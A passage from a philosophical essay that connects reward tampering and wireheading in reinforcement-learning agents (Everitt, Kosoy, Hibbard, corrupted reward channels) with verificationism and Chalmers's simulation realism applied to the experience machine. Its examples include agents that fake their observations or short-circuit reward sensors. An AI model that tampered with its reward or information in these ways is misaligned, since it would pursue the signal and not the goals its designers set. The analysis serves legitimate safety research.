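$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3},$$

and the program prefers the neutral result. They compare the forbidden plan to checking the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. Their theorem covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and they leave longer sequences as an open question. *Value learners and wireheading*, another LessWrong post, warns that an agent with a starting utility function and rules for updating it can develop in surprising directions, including some that resemble wireheading.

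Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has no incentive to tamper with that function. To address tampering with the information, they consider history-based and belief-based rewards.

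A history-based reward, such as the rule that counted only uncovered green windows, depends on everything the agent has done and observed. It removes the incentive for any trick that the rule can detect.

A belief-based reward depends on what the agent believes about the hidden state. Suppose the keeper is 80% sure that the plant is alive and gets a reward equal to this probability. The window is right nine times out of ten. If the keeper looks, the probability rises to about 97% after green and falls to about 31% after brown. Green has a probability of 0.74, so the average reward after looking is

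$$0.74 \times 0.973 + 0.26 \times 0.308 = 0.80,$$

which is the same as before. Hanging a screen doesn't help either, because a keeper who knows about the screen learns nothing from it and stays at 80%. Honest looking is still useful if the keeper can act on the result, for example by replanting after seeing brown.

The keeper could still gain by tampering with its belief. If it took a pill that erased its memory of hanging the screen, the painted green would raise the probability to 97%, and a reward based on the later belief would rise too. The designers can prevent this by applying Dewey's remedy to beliefs instead of values, so that the keeper uses its present beliefs to judge the future in which it takes the pill.

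### Rewards that leave no trace

All these designs assume that the agent can learn something about the variable it values from its experience. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example where this assumption fails. The agent has only one possible observation, so it never learns which of its two actions leads to the state worth 1 rather than the state worth 0.

The earlier version of this example gave the two possibilities equal probability. Suppose instead that the agent starts out 70% sure that the first action is the good one. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the first action has an expected value of $0.5 + 0.7 \times 9 = 6.8$, and always taking the second has an expected value of $0.5 + 0.3 \times 9 = 3.2$. Every observation is the same, so the agent stays 70% sure and always takes the first action. If it is wrong, it never finds out and gets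 0.5 out of a possible 9.5.

Kosoy explains that replacing the invisible reward with the agent's expectation of it removes this loss without making the agent do any better. The loss is the gap between the agent and an imaginary agent that knows the truth. After the replacement, the imaginary agent also has to calculate its reward as if it didn't know the truth, so the gap closes.

The problem is much milder if the agent can sometimes observe the reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, studies agents that can't always see their rewards and may, for instance, have to ask a human, whose answers they can learn from.

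### What a corrupted signal can teach

A variable can also leave misleading traces. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which Everitt wrote with a different group of colleagues, models this as a *corrupt reward* decision process. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, but the agent sees

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)),$$

where the function $C_s$ may change the number. In one example, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum.

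No agent can do reliably well without some assumption about how the reward signal can go wrong. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent acts for $n$ steps. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which each true reward $x$ becomes $1 - x$, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same as in the original. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both. If its total true reward is $G$ in the first world, it is $n - G$ in the mirror world.

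Let $M$ be the most that any agent could earn in the first world and $m$ the least. The best possible total in the mirror world is then $n - m$. The agent falls short of the best total by $M - G$ in the first world and by $G - m$ in the mirror world. These shortfalls add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is at least half of $M - m$. The worst possible agent would fall short by $M - m$ in the first world. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but as far as it can tell, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

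Everitt and his colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that good states are common, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even so, an agent that aims at the *true* reward, and treats the observed reward only as evidence, can lose almost everything. If it can't learn which states are corrupt, it usually ends up treating one particular reading as the best sign of a high true reward, and a corrupt state may give that reading. Hibbard's agent also uses observations as evidence, so it can still be wrong even though its utility function removes the motive for self-deception.

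The problem arises because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Suppose one state reports a reward of 0 for itself, another reports 1 for itself, and at most one of them is corrupt. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If both states instead report 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the reports must be right, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

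More generally, if at most $k$ states are corrupt, an agent can learn all the true rewards as long as it gets information about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2k$ different states, in which case the majority must be right. Stories can provide this kind of evidence because people can hear them almost anywhere and they can describe any situation. A careful human evaluation in the laboratory where the robot was built can also provide it. Watching a supervisor act helps less, since the supervisor's actions mostly concern what is within reach. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* notes that people combine many such sources, including pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents' judgments.

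Without richer data, an agent can limit the damage by choosing at random among the many states that look good, instead of going to the one that looks best. If one state in a thousand is corrupt and the easy conditions hold, the average loss per step is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Agreement between many sources doesn't rule out every illusion, because no agent can tell a world without corruption from one in which every source is corrupt in the same way. In another example from the paper, a robot misreads what a human does in one room. Its observations would be exactly the same if it had read the human correctly, so it has to rely on its prior, which makes it more likely that its senses are working. The robot concludes that the human likes that room and stays there for good.

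### How a prior chooses between equal predictions

Bayes's rule shows why such a choice is permanent. For two models $q_1$ and $q_2$,

$$\frac{P(q_1 \mid h)}{P(q_2 \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid q_1)}{P(h \mid q_2)} \times \frac{\rho(q_1)}{\rho(q_2)}.$$

If the two models always make the same predictions, the first fraction on the right is always 1, so the agent's relative confidence in them never changes from its prior value.

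Suppose the keeper has two such models. In one, there is a living plant behind the glass. In the other, somebody has secretly fitted a screen that turns brown exactly as often as plants die. If the second program is 10 bits longer, its prior is 1,024 times smaller, so the keeper is 99.9% sure that the plant is there, on the first day and every day after. Hibbard's agent gives the screen no weight because it keeps only the best program.

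The 10 bits depend on the language the programs are written in. Translating a program from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator. When models make different predictions, enough evidence will outweigh this number. Here there is no such evidence, so a language with a short word for "painted screen" could permanently reverse the keeper's conclusion.

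This makes the prior hard to separate from the agent's values. Let $p$ be the agent's probability for the first model, and let $u_1(a)$ and $u_2(a)$ be the value of action $a$ if the first or the second model is true. The agent chooses the action with the highest

$$p\,u_1(a) + (1 - p)\,u_2(a).$$

An agent that is 90% sure of the first model and cares equally about what happens in both will always act like an agent that is 50% sure and cares nine times as much about what happens in the first. No evidence bears on which model is correct, so showing the agents evidence can't distinguish them, as it could if they differed on most other beliefs. The prior therefore acts as part of the utility function.

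In his 2013 note, Hibbard admits that his approach needs an accurate model, but he thinks agents with bad models will have simpler problems than wireheading. Somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. They could correct that mistake by looking more closely at the pistol, but no amount of looking would expose the secret screen.

A predictive utility avoids the choice between these models because it assigns the same value to the plant and the secret screen. The prior can matter again, though, if somebody starts with values for the states of one model and wants to extend them to every predictive state. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that many extensions may agree on the original states, and suggests choosing the one with the shortest description. No such extension exists, however, if the original values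 rank the plant above a perfect copy of it.

The same reasoning applies to an agent whose observations have come from a simulation since its first day. A model with plants, rooms and windows explains everything the agent has seen. A second model adds an outside world containing a computer that simulates the plants and rooms. It predicts the same observations but usually needs a longer program, so a simplicity prior favours the first. The agent concludes that it lives in an ordinary world. If its designers told it to keep plants alive, it finds the simulated plants in its model and looks after them.

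Polly, who entered the experience machine as a baby, would be in much the same position. Someone who remembers entering Nozick's tank as an adult would not be, because any good model of their history has to include the tank.

Sometimes the simplest model of an agent's observations is one in which the agent lives in a simulation. Arbital's program could model only classical atoms, so the shortest explanation it found for its quantum experiments was a simulation. A simulation might also contain faults that are easier to explain if a computer is running the world. In that case, the models with and without the computer make different predictions, and the agent can learn which is right.

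Hibbard's toy environment would allow a sealed illusion as well. Suppose somebody else had held the switch on from the first step and fed the agent observations from a second set of three variables that followed the same rules. The agent would have learned the rules of the second set, including the one variable it never observes. It would then have matched that variable at every step and calculated its utility as the maximum of 1.

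## Whether a perfect simulation leaves anything to care about

Hibbard's agent could never find out that it was tracking a second set of variables, and it isn't obvious that it would have missed anything. The same doubt applies to people. Suppose a computer runs a sealed copy of our whole world, with the same physical laws, that responds to whatever its inhabitant does. Someone with a predictive utility must value life in the copy and life in the original equally. Someone with a hidden-state utility can still prefer one of them, but it is unclear whether the difference they care about is real.

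Nozick told readers to set aside questions about what reality is and how anyone could know it. But whether a sealed simulation is missing anything depends on the answers to those questions.

### A claim that changes no expectations

Verificationism is the view that a claim about the world has meaning only if it affects what someone should expect to observe. The logical positivists once held a very strict version, but according to *Logical positivism*, Rudolf Carnap retreated from it within a decade and Hans Reichenbach later developed a milder version based on probabilities.

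*This Territory Does Not Exist*, a 2020 LessWrong post, defends the idea. It turns Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, to begin every question of belief by asking what you anticipate, into a theory of meaning. In the post's example, someone describes a world that has no causal connection with ours, then adds that this world "really exists". The addition changes nobody's expectations, and nobody the writer asked could explain what it means.

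The writer takes the same view of our own world. We can use a physical theory to predict when a falling ball will land without believing that the theory describes something that exists. The writer accepts saying that electrons exist, as shorthand for expecting experiences that fit a model with electrons in it. The writer doesn't apply this view to mathematical claims.

Applied to a sealed simulation, the argument is:

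1. A claim about what exists has content only if it changes what somebody should expect to observe.
2. "I live in the ordinary world and not in a sealed simulation" changes no expectations.
3. Nobody can have a preference about a claim that has no content.
4. Therefore, nobody can really care which of the two they live in.

The writer defends premise 3 in the comments under the post, arguing that it makes sense to want a unicorn, even though nobody can get one, but not to want to both have a unicorn and not have it. The writer thinks that wanting one's world to "really exist" is confused in the same way as wanting both. When a reader objected that climbing Mount Everest requires a real Mount Everest, the writer answered that having the experience of climbing it does not. Nozick's readers want to climb the mountain, so they would see this answer as substituting the experience for the climb,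 which is what they refuse to do.

Verificationists can still object to many illusions. A reader of the post pointed out that people who only want their observations to match their predictions can bias the observations, as the delusion box does. The reader's example was a thermometer that shows 22°C when the temperature is really 24°C. The writer replied that we can call a thermometer biased, without mentioning reality, if it consistently disagrees with other thermometers. By the same standard, the keeper's loose screen is an illusion because lifting it gives a different result from leaving it alone.

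The writer adds that if every thermometer since the first had been one degree off, there would be no bias, only a different scale. A sealed simulation would likewise contain no error, because every check would agree with every other. But shifting a temperature scale changes only the numbers people use. A verificationist has to explain away the impression that somebody who covers a dead plant with a permanent screen has changed more than a convention.

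*The Short Case for Verificationism*, which followed a month later, takes a different route. It starts from the level IV multiverse, the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematically possible world exists. The argument has three premises:

1. The level IV multiverse is possible.
2. If it is possible, we can't know that we are not in it.
3. If we are in it, claims about what exists in our world are meaningless, because we exist both in worlds where they are true and in worlds where they are false.

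On this view, we can't know that claims about which world you live in are meaningful. If one person with exactly your experiences lived in an ordinary world and another with the same experiences lived in a computer simulation, you would be both of them, so there would be no answer to which world is yours.

One reader pointed out that this shows only that nobody can know verificationism is false, which is compatible with its being false. The same reader doubted premise 3 of the earlier argument because it treats all the copies as one person. If they are separate people, each copy either lives in a simulation or doesn't, but can't tell which. Although the theory suggests that some utility functions are incoherent, the writer doesn't insist on this conclusion about values and prefers to let utility functions "range broadly". Without premise 3, a sealed simulation could leave something to care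 about even if verificationism were true.

Another problem with saying that the difference changes no expectations is that it depends on whose expectations count. The scientists who look after Polly can see her in the tank, so "Polly is in a tank" affects what they expect to see when they open the laboratory door. If any observer's expectations count, Polly can wonder whether the claim is true even though she can't check it, and the verificationist argument applies only to simulations with nobody outside. If only the speaker's expectations count, the claim is meaningless when Polly makes it, even though it is meaningful when a scientist does.

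The writer's position is close to the second option and has a serious drawback. *This Territory Does Not Exist* also treats the question of whether other people have inner experiences as meaningless. The writer admits that this makes it hard to say why anyone should help other people, but suspects that "it all adds up to normality". The writer also thinks altruism is hard to justify on any view, which may be true, but most people who want to help a friend at least think they know what they want.

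The timing of the expectations also matters. Another reader imagined rolling a die, seeing a six and then erasing the memory. The writer accepted that the claim "the die showed a six" would then be meaningless, since it has no bearing on future predictions. Similarly, once somebody in an experience machine has forgotten entering it, the claim "I am in a tank" changes none of their expectations. But they have to choose the day before, when "I will be in a tank tomorrow" still leads them to expect technicians and electrodes.

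### The spaceship and the choice before entry

Yudkowsky rejects verificationism because he thinks some claims are true even though nobody will ever be able to test them. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), he imagines sending a photon into the empty space between clusters of galaxies. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon eventually gets so far away that it can never again affect anyone here. In *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), he adds that even if a mirror then reflected it straight back towards Earth, it would never arrive.

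Yudkowsky thinks the photon continues to exist, and that concluding this requires no separate assumption about the photon. We believe certain physical laws because they explain a great deal of evidence, and these laws imply that photons don't vanish when they get too far away. He calls this belief in the *implied invisible*. Believing without evidence that this photon has hit a speck of dust would be belief in an *additional invisible*, and the probability we assign to that collision should stay at whatever it was before.

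The distinction is useful for simulations too. Somebody who remembers climbing into a tank has good reason to think their body is still there, because attaching electrodes to a body doesn't make it disappear. For somebody with no such memory and no other evidence of a simulation, a hidden computer behind the whole world is an additional thing they can't observe. The probability that it exists then depends on the prior, and nothing they see will change it.

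The verificationist writer replies that the photon was never supposed to vanish. Physicists can keep it in their model, but the model is for making predictions, so there is no reason to care what else it contains. Yudkowsky's spaceship example is meant to supply a reason. The ship travels at almost the speed of light to a distant cluster of galaxies, where its passengers will found a colony. By the time they arrive, they will be unable to send a message back. Somebody on Earth has to decide whether to pay for the ship so that these people can live happy lives. If we thought the ship would cease to exist on the way, we wouldn't send it.

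The same reasoning applies to people who have to decide whether to enter a sealed simulation:

1. Before the choice, a person can have evidence about which option leads to which future.
2. The futures can differ in ways that the person will never be able to observe afterwards.
3. A preference between them can change what the person does now.
4. A preference that changes what somebody does is not idle.
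5. Therefore, somebody can meaningfully care about a difference that they will never be able to observe.

Suppose two people are each offered a simulation with perfect copies of their friends. They would forget having entered, and life inside would be slightly more enjoyable than their present lives, by 0.1. The first person gives a weight of 0.3 to being with their actual friends and the second gives this no weight, so the first stays and the second enters. They agree about what each life would feel like, so the difference in weight explains why they choose differently.

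One of Yudkowsky's readers argues that a hungry person who decides to cook dinner is acting for a later self with whom they can never interact. Hunger leads us to produce a well-fed person in the future, just as compassion leads us to produce somebody else who feels good. On this view, acting for people whom no signal can reach is the same kind of action as cooking ourselves dinner.

A verificationist can answer that the options already differ in the present, since one involves technicians and a tank and the other involves going home. Similarly, launching a ship looks different from not launching one, and a sound hull looks different under inspection from a cracked one. The person can therefore choose based on present evidence, without having a preference about anything unobservable.

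This answer is right that preferences need evidence to guide a choice. Suppose one of two identical buttons launches a sound ship and the other launches a ship that will break up once it is out of reach. If the sender has no idea which is which, each button offers a 50% chance of a colony, so caring about the colony gives no reason to press one rather than the other.

But we can test whether the sender values the evidence or what it is evidence of. Suppose a successful launch is worth 1, the sound ship costs 0.3 and the cracked one costs 0.2. An engineer offers to falsely report that the cracked ship is sound. A sender who only wants a favourable report gets $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ from the sound ship and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ from the cracked one, and so accepts the offer. A sender who wants there to be a colony gets 0.7 from the sound ship and −0.2 from the cracked one, and so refuses. The two keepers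 gave the same scores to replanting and to the fixed screen.

The verificationist can try to fix this by valuing a favourable report only when the sender's history contains no sign of forgery. But then the sender also has to rule out bribed welders, doctored photographs and other tricks. Each has to be ruled out because it would make the report a worse guide to whether there will be a colony. It is hard to see how the sender could list these tricks, or add a new one, without thinking about the colony.

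If the sender managed to write a complete list, the two descriptions of what the sender wants would lead to the same choices. This follows from Kosoy's result about replacing an unobservable reward with its expected value. The verificationist could then say that the colony is only a convenient part of the sender's model, just as atoms are a convenient way to predict chemical reactions. This reply keeps the theory of meaning but concedes the practical point, because the sender still pays more for the sound ship even though the two launches will always look the same from Earth.

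However, the colonists will observe their own lives, so somebody does observe the difference between a colony and a wreck. In another reader's example, somebody locks a person in a box, has them tortured for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence, but the victim still observes the torture. These cases show that people care about experiences they themselves will never learn about, but not that they care about differences nobody ever observes. The photon is a better example of such a difference, but hardly anybody minds what happens to it.

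This limit doesn't matter for most people considering a simulation, because the friends they leave behind will notice that they have gone. It would matter if everyone entered together. Even then, the last person to enter could first spend an afternoon setting up a sprinkler for a forest that nobody would ever see again. That person's preference about the forest would affect a real choice. It is harder to say whether the preference would be reasonable, and the argument from choice before entry doesn't settle that question.

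### When the simulation is somebody's real world

Realists have to explain how anyone can talk about a ship that will never affect them again. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky answers that words can refer to things through chains of causes. The speaker saw the shipyard that built the ship, so we can follow the chain back from the speaker to the shipyard and then forward to the ship.

Hilary Putnam had applied a similar idea about reference to simulations in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never had anything to do with him. Putnam then imagined that everyone has always been a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that produces all their experiences. Their word "tree" has no causal link to real trees, so if it refers to anything, it refers to whatever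 in the computer regularly causes their experiences of trees.

On Putnam's account, when a brain that has always been in a vat thinks that there is a tree in front of it, the thought can be true. But its thought "we are brains in a vat" is false, because its word "vat" doesn't refer to the container it is floating in. Putnam was arguing about meaning and scepticism, and he didn't claim that life in a vat is as good as any other.

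Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, also argues that people who have always lived in a simulation are mostly right about their world. He compares discovering that we live in one to discovering quantum mechanics, which changed what physicists believe tables are made of without showing that there are no tables. In his view, accepting that we live in a simulation means accepting that computation underlies physics, that our minds are outside physical space but interact with it, and that somebody outside that space created our world. People have long believed versions of the last two claims without concluding that ordinary objects don't exist.

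His view supports the following argument about value:

1. The word "tree", when a lifelong inhabitant uses it, refers to whatever plays the role of trees in that person's world.
2. In a lifelong simulation, computational processes play this role.
3. So the inhabitant's trees are real, and most of the inhabitant's everyday beliefs about them are true.
4. A life in which most everyday beliefs are true is not worse on the ground that it is an illusion.

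Chalmers calls the view in step 3 *simulation realism*. Like verificationism, it doesn't treat the lifelong inhabitant as deceived. Unlike verificationists, Chalmers thinks the claim that we live in a simulation is either true or false, even though we can't know it is false. He also rejects George Berkeley's view that appearance is reality. He thinks a simulated tree is real because a computer process causes people to see it and makes it behave like a tree.

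Terry Horgan objects that we know from experience what space is like, and that nothing in a computer is arranged in that way. When a brain in a vat thinks that one tree is taller than another, it applies this idea of space to things that don't fit it, so its belief is false. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a reply to critics of his book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers answers that the same reasoning would make many of our ordinary beliefs false. Apples seem to have a simple quality of redness on their surface, and physicists have found no such quality, but apples are still red. Similarly, space seems to be absolute, and according to relativity it isn't, but it is still true that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall.

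Christopher Peacocke supports the objection by imagining a world with two dimensions of space, in which sounds can move up and down in pitch and affect each other only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then does some of what a third dimension would do, but it doesn't seem to be a dimension of space. Chalmers replies that if we discovered that pitch had also caused all our experiences of the third dimension, we would say we had learned what that dimension is made of. He finds the case less clear if pitch causes no such experiences.

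This reply works well for a lifelong sealed simulation, because the simulation's processes affect each other in the right ways and cause the right experiences. It assumes that being a tree, or being a certain height, means playing the right role. People who think a tree must also be made of a particular kind of stuff will not accept this, but they should then be uneasy about quantum mechanics too.

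### Moving in mid-life

Chalmers defends the everyday beliefs of an envatted brain only if it has always been in a vat. This condition matters because the causal account of reference works differently for people who move into a vat later.

Suppose the keeper has looked after a real plant for twenty years and then enters a sealed simulation containing a perfect copy of the room. The next morning the keeper thinks, "My plant is still alive." The thought is false, because "my plant" refers to the real plant, which is now drying out in the old room. It would be false even if the keeper had forgotten the move, since reference depends on the actual history of the keeper's words, not on what the keeper remembers.

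After many years inside, the keeper's general words might come to refer to simulated things as well. Simulated plants would have caused most of the keeper's recent thoughts about plants, so "plants need light" would plausibly be about them too. Names for particular people and things are less likely to shift. A man who left his sister outside is still thinking of her when he wonders how she is, even if he has talked to her simulated copy every day for thirty years.

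This supports the distinction between Polly and the person in Nozick's original story. Polly entered as a baby, so under simulation realism, most of her beliefs about her surroundings can be true if her machine simulates a world for her to act in. Someone who enters at forty has a house, a job and a family outside, and the simulated ones are different ones even if they are real.

Chalmers also points out in *Reality+* that Nozick's machine runs a programme chosen in advance, whereas a person in a virtual world makes choices and the world responds. His earlier definition of a matrix likewise requires the person's mind to send outputs to the simulation as well as receive inputs from it. A recording contains only a sequence of experiences and nothing that behaves like a tree over time, which weakens the case for saying that the person in the tank is seeing anything. Bramble's version of the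 machine, which lets people choose, is closer to a virtual world.

Chalmers argues that we can live a *good* life in a simulation. Nozick asked in 1989 whether plugging in would be the best life, or tied for best, so both can be right. Simulation realism removes one reason for thinking that life in a simulation is worthless, which is that it is all an illusion. It doesn't show that someone with a life elsewhere would lose nothing by moving, and it doesn't answer Nozick's complaint that the machine confines people to a world that other people made.

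### Friends without minds

Simulation realism is also less reassuring if some of the people in the simulation have no minds. The man's simulated sister, for example, might be a program that produces all the right words and expressions but feels nothing.

A simulated tree does everything we expect of a tree, so we can call it a tree. It is much less clear that we can call a simulated sister a sister. When the man hopes that his sister is happy, he hopes that she feels happy, not only that she will smile and say so. He knows happiness from his own experience, so his word "happy" already refers to a feeling. If the simulated figure has no feelings, "she is happy" is false, however long he has lived in the simulation. A lifelong inhabitant such as Polly would also be wrong to call the figure happy.

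Chalmers's account allows for this kind of error. It puts the inhabitant's own mind outside the simulated physical world, so the inhabitant can be sure of having a mind but can't tell from a figure's behaviour whether there is a mind behind it.

Some philosophers think that a program could not behave exactly like a person in every possible situation without having a mind. If they are right, a perfect copy of a friend would be a person, even in a sealed simulation. Yudkowsky makes the narrower claim that no universe could match ours atom for atom but contain no consciousness. But a simulated figure need not match a human brain atom for atom. It only has to produce the same behaviour in front of the inhabitant, and an actor somewhere else could control it. An actor playing the inhabitant's sister would have a mind but would not love him.

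A strict first-person verificationist has to say that the mindless sister and the real one are the same in every meaningful respect. This is the hardest consequence of the view to accept. A verificationist who counts everyone's observations can avoid it, because only the real sister has observations of her own.

### Where the views agree and where they divide

The table compares what each view implies for four cases. "Verificationist" means the strict version, on which only the person's own expectations count.

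| Case | Verificationist | Realist | Simulation realist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper can lift a screen to check on the plant | The difference is meaningful | The difference is meaningful | The difference is meaningful |
| Somebody has always lived in a sealed simulation with other conscious people | There is no further fact to care about | There is a further fact, but no evidence of it | The simulated world is real |
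| An adult can enter a simulation and leave friends behind | Only expected experiences matter, including those before entry | The friends can be a reason to stay | The friends can be a reason to stay |
| Somebody secretly replaces a friend with a mindless figure | Nothing meaningful changes | The friend is gone | The friend is gone, and the figure is not a new one |

In the second case, all three views lead to the same practical advice. People who have always lived in a sealed simulation should go on watering their plants, keeping their promises and looking after their friends. A verificationist would say that living well could not mean anything else. A realist would say that they have no evidence to justify living differently, and a simulation realist would say that the plants and friends are fully real. The disagreement affects what people should do only when somebody can enter or leave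 the simulation, or when it is uncertain who else has a mind.

It also matters whether the person is entering or leaving the simulation. Suppose someone has lived in a simulation for forty years, among conscious friends who also grew up there, then learns about it and gets the chance to leave for good. A simulation realist can advise this person to stay for the same reason an adult outside might refuse to enter, which is that the people and places they care about are where they already live. Half of De Brigard's Monaco group chose to stay. Someone who wants contact with the deepest level of reality would have a reason to leave, but could not be sure of finding it, because the world outside might also be a simulation.
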